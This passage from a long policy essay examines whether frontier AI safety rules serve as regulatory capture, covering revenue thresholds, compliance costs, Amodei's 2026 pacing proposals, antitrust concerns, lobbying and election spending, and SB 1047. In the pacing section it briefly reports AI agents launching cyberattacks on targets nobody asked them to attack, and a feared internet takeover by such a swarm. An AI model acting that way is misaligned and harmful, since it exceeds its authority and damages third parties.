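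These thresholds protect the firms that entry-barrier capture would normally target. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells little falls below the revenue threshold, however large its models. A new AI laboratory inside a big company falls above it because affiliates' revenue counts, but that kind of entrant is best able to afford compliance. Someone concerned only with safety would probably not have chosen a revenue threshold, since a developer's low revenue does not make a dangerous model safer. California's legislature gave up some protection to spare small firms, which is the opposite of what Stigler's theory would predict for a law written for incumbents.

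The European Union's AI Act is less generous to small firms. It has no revenue threshold, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. A small European company could therefore face the same evaluation and security duties as Google, although the Code of Practice makes some allowance for smaller firms.

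Computing thresholds also cover more companies over time if legislators don't change them, because computation gets cheaper every year. The details of coverage are therefore a natural place to look for industry influence. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal law described preemption in far more detail than threshold definitions, leaving policymakers to decide which companies the law would cover.

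### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Complying with safety rules costs a company roughly the same however much it sells. The company has to write a framework, track incidents and pay an auditor, and the amount of work depends more on the number and capability of its models than on the number of its customers.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Cost under a $500 million threshold |
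|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | None |
| $250 million | 4% | None |
| $510 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without a threshold, the burden relative to revenue is a thousand times heavier for the smallest firm than for the largest. The threshold exempts the two smallest firms, apart from any lighter duties, but not the third, whose relative burden is about a hundred times that of the largest. A fixed cost therefore favours the largest firms, but mainly over middle-sized firms that already have half a billion dollars in sales.

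The threshold also creates a small penalty for growing. If a firm with $499 million in revenue keeps half of each additional dollar as profit, it needs about $20 million of further sales to recover the $10 million cost of crossing the threshold. A firm that doubles its sales every year would grow that much in a couple of weeks, while one growing by 4% a year would need a full year.

Defenders of the laws often reply that the cost of training is already a much larger barrier. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A $10 million compliance bill would be 1% of $1 billion. The reply is convincing for a company that wants to build the best model in the world. It is less convincing for companies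 that catch up cheaply by copying published methods, which are the rivals incumbents have most reason to fear, because their training bills may be small enough for compliance costs to matter.

Stricter proposals would raise the costs. Anthropic's June framework would require covered developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, secure their model weights and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. These costs would burden a firm with $510 million in revenue much more than they would Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as a Lawfare commentary notes. He made a similar point in October 2025, when he responded to an accusation of capture by pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups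 were among Anthropic's most important customers.

### Amodei's pacing proposals

The argument changed in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

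Amodei's plan had three steps, which could overlap. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

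In November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems building their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

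Leaders of rival companies responded favourably to the September essay, including Altman, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Also in September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter with a similar request, urging all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Amodei writes that a White House accord later advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The November outline met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, Eva Terry of National Review reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

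Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, when he said it was pursuing a capture strategy based on fear-mongering and damaging start-ups. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, makes a more detailed case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, because the government would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company can benefit from a rule it pays to comply with, as long as its competitors pay more.

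Karpf's facts also fit a more charitable account. A company that voluntarily adopts a costly safeguard puts itself at a disadvantage, and a rule that requires everyone to adopt it removes the disadvantage. Anthropic would support such a rule under either account, but its rivals should resist a rule designed to hurt them. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the September plan, which counts against the idea that it served Anthropic at their expense. Their support is still consistent with a plan that would benefit all four companies at the expense of customers or of firms outside the group.

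### Whom a waiting period would help

Whether a 60 to 90 day wait protects the leaders depends on who has to observe it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models early that month. The table assumes that a leader has just finished a model, that a follower will match it in three months, and that each needs six months of work to produce the next generation. It counts months from when the leader finished its current model.

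| Who waits | Leader's next model | Follower's next model | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Everyone, 60 days | Month 8 | Month 11 | 3 months |
| Everyone, 90 days | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Only the leader, 60 days | Month 8 | Month 9 | 1 month |
| Only the leader, 90 days | Month 9 | Month 9 | None |

If every company waits 90 days, their order and the time between them stay the same. But being first becomes somewhat less valuable, because the leader has the best model to itself for three months out of every nine instead of three out of every six.

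If only the leader waits, the follower could overtake it. After a second round with a 60-day wait, the leader would finish in month 16 and the follower in month 15. A law that bound only American companies would therefore help Chinese developers, and a law that exempted small firms would help any of them that were close behind. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. A 90-day wait that did not apply to Ergo would halve that gap in one round, although an exemption for small firms would not cover Amazon.

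The example probably overstates how quickly a follower would catch up. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and released models, so they would slow down too if the leaders did. They also tend to have fewer chips. The result also depends on how a statute defined "much stronger". Comparing a model with the developer's own previous one would make both leaders and followers wait, while comparing it with the best model anywhere would rarely delay followers and so would handicap the leader.

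This fits poorly with a simple charge of entry-barrier capture, because the waiting period burdens the leaders more than any other part of the plan. That burden does explain why Amodei wants coordination. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that would lose its lead by slowing alone can keep it if everyone slows together, which benefits the company commercially whether or not safety is the motive.

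Export controls do more to hold back competitors than anything else in the package. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's supply of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei endorses three bills for that purpose. Chinese laboratories make the best open-weight models and are among Anthropic's closest competitors on price. The controls have a national security rationale that predates Anthropic's lobbying, and many people with no stake in the company support them. Still, unlike published safety frameworks, they keep a necessary input away from rivals.

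### The antitrust question

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in his September essay that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

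Accounts differ on how much the companies wanted. Stan describes the waiver as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Permission to agree on a release schedule would clearly restrict competition, whereas permission to compare safety tests might not.

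Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry" together with an antitrust exemption, and that everyone should be deeply suspicious of the combination. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

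Ferguson's worry about the combination is economically sound. An agreement among a few companies to hold back tends to collapse because an outsider can take their customers by moving faster, and if the state only keeps outsiders out, the companies inside still compete. A durable cartel needs both the agreement and the barrier to entry, and the Civil Aeronautics Board provided both by controlling fares and routes. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) uses the airlines as its model for what AI companies might do. The comparison would fit if Congress let the leading developers set a common pace and also required newcomers to get permission to enter. The state laws in force do neither. The power to block models that Amodei and some senators favour could become such a permission requirement, depending on how officials used it against new firms.

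On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats the essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

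American courts generally protect companies' requests for legislation from antitrust claims, even when the requested law would hurt competitors, so legislators have to spot attempts to create entry barriers themselves. The lawsuit concerns a different harm, collusion among established firms, and newcomers outside the agreement might profit from it.

Good motives are a poor defence to collusion. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. One of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case and warned against asking agencies to trade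 off competition against safety.

Most of the experts in that survey opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, through a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. One respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found that legal uncertainty was deterring laboratories from serious collaboration, even though many forms of collaboration might survive scrutiny.

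These views are compatible. Companies have a real legal problem, but a letter about a specific plan would solve much of it. Asking for a broad exemption when a narrow remedy is available is better evidence of an anticompetitive aim than supporting audits or incident reports. Congress could also set the speed limit itself, which would require no exemption. Companies would then obey a law instead of an agreement with their competitors, and the public could see the terms.

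### Bootleggers and Baptists

Much of this debate is about whether Amodei and the others are sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle, then at the FTC, offered a way around that question in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle argued that lasting social regulation tends to have both kinds of supporter, who don't need to conspire or even meet. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers have the money and the motive to keep the rule in place.

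The theory is most useful for explaining the details of a rule. In the 1970s, environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Congress could have let power stations meet a sulphur limit by burning cleaner coal from the western states, but the federal rules that followed the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act effectively required new coal-fired stations to install scrubbers whichever coal they burned. This protected eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur. Mining interests did much to shape how the government pursued the environmentalists' goal.

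In AI, the Baptists would be the researchers, campaigners and legislators who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be the leading developers. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, drew this comparison in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) and warned of a government-protected cartel of AI companies. The comparison is imperfect because some people fit both roles. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

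If Yandle is right, the bootleggers' influence should show up in details that the Baptists would not have chosen. The revenue thresholds are such a detail, but they favour small firms. Amodei's positions on liability and state law also count against the idea that the rules protect the industry. He wants federal rules to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits, although a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz, a commentator who fits the Baptist role and is much more worried about AI than Amodei is, agrees with him on both points but objects that Anthropic wants too little regulation and that its idea of good safety practice is still woefully inadequate.

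The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that rules adopted in the name of AI safety run a serious risk of capture, and that people deciding whether to regulate should weigh this risk. That seems right, but how much weight it deserves depends on the likelihood and size of the loss. In the earlier example of a regulation with benefits of 100 and costs of 40, a capture loss of 70 made the rule worse than nothing. If there is a 50% chance of that loss, the expected loss is 35 and the regulation is still worth 25 on average. The probability would have to reach about 86% to wipe out the gain. The argument is also stronger against licensing, where officials can give an incumbent something valuable, than against a duty to publish a safety framework, which offers much less to capture.

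### The accusation as a tactic

Those who accuse the biggest AI developers of using safety rules to keep competitors out have interests too. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that might have to comply. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the Trump administration, which has tried to stop states from regulating AI. If voters believe that safety rules are a plot by the biggest developers, legislators have a reason to pass nothing, and a developer that wants no rules can avoid them without having to argue that its models are safe.

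Yandle's theory also applies to opponents of regulation. People who sincerely care about open-source software or small business make the moral case against it, and some very large companies benefit when that case succeeds. If those companies use the accusation of regulatory capture to defeat a rule that would have protected the public, the result is itself a form of capture, known as corrosive capture.

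None of this makes the accusation false. Ferguson's point about combining entry barriers with an exemption would be just as strong if a disinterested academic had made it. But anyone making the accusation must still identify the clause that excludes competitors, the firms it excludes and the resulting public loss. The case against the state laws now in force is weak on the first two. The case against a broad antitrust exemption is stronger, and the case against a licensing requirement would be stronger still.

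People who allege capture also propose different remedies. Sacks uses the charge to argue against new rules for developers. Karpf uses it to argue for government enforcement with serious penalties, because he thinks evaluators who depend on the industry's goodwill will end up serving it. Timothy Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) similarly criticises Trump for saying that no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Having no rules would also suit at least some of the incumbents that critics fear will write the rules in their own favour.

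## Lobbying and campaign money from AI companies

Companies that want strict safety rules and those that want weak ones both pay for lobbying and election advertising, and American law makes part of that spending public. In Stigler's theory, campaign money is one of the main things an industry can offer a politician in return for regulation, so the public spending records are an obvious place to look for evidence of capture. The records show how much a company spent but rarely what it asked for.

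### What the public records contain

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs people to lobby the US federal government files a report every quarter. The report gives the company's total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It lists the subjects the lobbyists raised, usually with bill numbers, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It doesn't divide the total by subject, name the officials contacted or state whether the company supported a bill. The lack of a breakdown by subject matters most for the biggest spenders. According to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the five largest technology companies lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety as well as AI, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's total, for example, concerns AI safety rules.

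The reports have other limitations. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally meets senators need not be named. Companies report lobbying in Sacramento and Albany separately, under state rules, although the binding American laws on frontier AI are state laws. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, but a client's total already includes its payments to them, so adding the two counts that money twice.

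The European Union's Transparency Register lists companies' own estimates of their yearly lobbying costs, as ranges. Companies must register before they can meet European commissioners or senior officials, and the Commission publishes a list of those meetings with their subjects. Researchers can use that list to count the companies that met officials about AI, which they can't do with the American reports. But they can't follow spending from one quarter to the next.

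American lobbying reports name the lobbyists, so researchers can count them by employer. Wei and colleagues cite a count, now out of date, that found industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023. This suggests that officials heard mostly from companies. It doesn't show that the companies agreed with each other, since lobbyists for Anthropic and Meta count towards the same total whatever they argue for.

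### What the companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their lobbying spending from a low base. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* that they spent $1.6 million and $1 million respectively in the first quarter of 2026, both records at the time. Over the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

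Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The most recent separate total for the chipmaker Nvidia is for 2025 and comes from Issue One, a political reform group, as reported by Particle.news in *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

| Company | Latest separate figure | Change |
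|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (July to September 2026) | $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 |
| Google | About $6.5 million (January to June 2026) | Roughly flat |
| Microsoft | About $5 million (January to June 2026) | Roughly flat |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million (January to June 2026) | Nearly tripled in a year |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million (January to June 2026) | Nearly doubled in a year |
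| Nvidia | Almost $5 million (all of 2025) | Nearly eight times the 2024 total |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Lobbying spending kept rising over the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than other counts of the same filings, so its growth rate is more useful than its dollar figures.

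Specialist AI companies still spend little on lobbying by the standards of the technology industry. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending between January and June by 11 technology companies and their main trade associations.

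A separate analysis by Issue One (2026) found that the six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about three for every five voting members of Congress. Thirty of the lobbyists worked for private lobbying firms that represented at least two of the six companies, a small sign that the companies share interests despite their public quarrels over regulation.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

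Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or attack candidates as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but when a nonprofit gives them money, they list the nonprofit and often leave out the nonprofit's own donors.

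Leading the Future, the larger network, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another affiliate, American Mission, supports Republicans. Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each in one quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding up the committees' receipts counts that money twice.

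Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. It consists of a nonprofit and three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had given nothing further, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of the money therefore came from other donors, whom the group doesn't have to name because it is a nonprofit.

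Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. That restriction is probably weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic's money pays for the group's staff and policy campaigns, the group can spend other donors' money on advertising.

The full amount is hard to determine. Molly White, a technology writer who tracks this spending, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. That total is higher partly because it counts donations rather than spending and includes groups that don't disclose their donors. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than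 $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### What happened to the candidates

The most expensive fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

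Lasher had co-sponsored the same state law and also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a victory for the side that wants weak rules. He was the favourite before the advertising began, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind him, according to Fortune (2026). According to a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026), the heavy advertising mostly made Bores better known.

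*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers the other races, and the table lists the main ones that drew AI money. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative pro-AI group outside the two networks. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future affiliates: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
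| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
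| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |

The South Carolina figure is Stan's, and White's count is closer to $4.1 million. By either count, the industry spent more on this race than on any other competitive general election. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", won.

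Public First did somewhat better in this list, mainly because of Colorado, but it also backed losing candidates. Neither network spent much on close contests in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

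Spending small amounts on candidates in safe seats raises a super PAC's success rate, which makes it look more powerful than it is, and may earn some goodwill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose methods the AI groups borrowed. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

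AI money also became a target in campaigns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about the accountability of technology companies in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. One attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep running on the issue, so its view of how well the message worked deserves some caution, but the advertisements are public. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

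Stigler's bargain between industries and politicians depends on most voters not noticing it. Voters noticed this one, partly because they disliked data centres near their homes and feared for their jobs. When voters notice, Peltzman's model predicts that politicians will move towards the public. The money may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many votes Graham would have received without it, and candidates in trouble tend to attract late money.

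### What lobbying buys

Studies of whether lobbying pays disagree because they measure different things. The most striking results come from individual tax breaks. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, examines a 2004 law that let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. It compares what companies spent lobbying for the provision with the tax they saved, and finds a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent.

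That estimate probably overstates what lobbying achieves, because it is based on a campaign that succeeded and attributes the whole saving to it. It excludes the many companies that lobbied for other tax breaks and got nothing, and Congress might have passed some version of the holiday anyway.

Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns to Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examines the energy policies proposed in the 2007–2008 Congress, whether or not they became law, and what energy companies spent lobbying on them. Kang estimated a model in which supporters and opponents each choose how much to spend, knowing that the other side is doing the same. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet its average return was over 130%.

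These results are compatible because laws can have such large financial effects on companies. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $2 billion, and the developer spends $4 million on lobbying that reduces the bill's chance of passing from 40% to 39.5%. The developer's expected cost falls by $10 million, two and a half times what it spent, but the bill is almost as likely to pass as before. Lobbying can therefore be an excellent investment for a company even if it changes the outcome of very few bills.

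*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, tracked the outcomes of 98 randomly sampled lobbying issues in Washington over four years, and drew on interviews with advocates on the different sides. The better-funded side was only slightly more likely to win. One reason is that wealthy organisations often faced wealthy opponents. Another is that policy usually stayed the same, since existing rules already reflected earlier fights and their defenders had only to prevent change.

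The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety, so a company that wants no rules is defending the status quo, while one that wants new rules needs a majority in both chambers and a president's signature. If both sides spend the same amount, the company that wants no rules has the advantage. Corrosive capture is therefore cheaper to achieve in Congress than entry-barrier capture, at least until a law exists. In states that already have laws, the companies defending those laws have the advantage.

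In *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether campaign contributions change votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the results were statistically insignificant or linked contributions to less support for the donor's position.

Donations seem to buy access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. All the members were donors, but the group mentioned this to only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the members were donors. Random assignment makes this the strongest design of the five, though it measures access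 to officials rather than influence on the content of laws.

These studies cover mature industries with established allies, and none concerns AI. AI companies are asking for the first rules in a new field, where legislators may have fewer fixed opinions and rely more on whoever explains the subject to them. That could make lobbying more effective than in energy or tax, though the backlash in 2026 suggests that public attention can also make it less effective.

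### A contest or a captured field

*Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), by the economist Gordon Tullock, gives a simple model of competition for political favours. Two sides want opposite outcomes, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If winning is worth $100 million to each side and one spends $25 million, the other does best by spending $25 million too. Their chances are then even, as they would be if neither had spent anything. If only one side organised, it could win with a token payment.

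Heavy spending often suggests that the outcome is in doubt. An industry that already controlled its regulator would have little reason to triple its lobbying budget or to pay for advertisements that made its opponents famous. In New York, the network that wanted stronger rules outspent the other by nearly two to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. Election filings show spending on the other side too, though he may well be right about most of the money. Lobbying reports can't settle the question because they don't give the companies' positions.

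The two networks compete only on the points where they disagree, and both draw on people who have made, or expect to make, a great deal of money from AI. If every large developer wanted the same clause, such as a broad antitrust exemption or a shield from lawsuits, their lobbyists would all push for it and the totals would not reveal this. Campaign Legal Center, which wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited political spending, argues further that the industry's money drowns out everyone else. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 136 races, but it is more plausible for the drafting of a bill, which few voters follow and on which unions and campaign groups have far fewer lobbyists.

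An expert Fortune interviewed about the Bores race thought the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state who was considering sponsoring an AI bill could see what happened to Bores and decide to work on something else. The threat may have lost some of its force after November, but state races are cheaper, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported in August that AI money had reached those too. Leading the Future also funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where lawmakers have been fighting over AI regulation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

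If fear of this kind of campaign led legislators to drop bills that would have protected the public, that would be corrosive capture under any definition in use, but it would not appear in any filing. A researcher would have to interview the legislators or find their abandoned drafts. Some legislators would have dropped their bills for other reasons, and those who acted out of fear would be unlikely to admit it.

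## How industry requests changed the text of AI safety laws

Companies' letters to legislators show what they asked for, which lobbying reports rarely do. A researcher can compare a letter with the next version of a bill to see which requests the drafters adopted. This method misses requests made in private meetings, and drafters may have made a change because somebody else wanted it. Even so, letters are the best available evidence on corrosive capture in AI. The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that AI rules would be missing, weak or lopsided, and 13 of them named direct advocacy by companies and trade associations as a means of influence.

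### SB 1047 and the letters of 2024

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, test for catastrophic abilities and be able to shut a model down. A new Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued a developer for inadequate precautions even if no one had been hurt.

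Some early changes made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption from some of the bill's duties. In June it also widened whistleblower protections, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for this, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to legislators.

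The companies objected to different things. Meta, which gave its models away, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require safety plans but let companies decide what went in them, and to hold a company responsible if a bad plan led to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials who prescribed them might lock in poor ones.

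On 15 August the bill's authors amended it. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and with SB 53, the narrower bill that California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 as passed, September 2025 |
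|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency and a board took over its main duties | No new regulator |
| Before any harm, penalise only missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk, but courts could still order a developer to act earlier | Penalties for failing to publish, report or follow the company's own framework, and for false statements |
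| Count the quality of the safety plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Adopted | No such clause |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and models | Dropped | Absent |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | Absent |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Protect only employees as whistleblowers | Contractors still covered, with lighter duties for their firms | Only employees responsible for safety risks |

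The August amendments would also require developers to publish redacted audit reports and the state to write binding rules for auditors, neither of which Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but was not certain.

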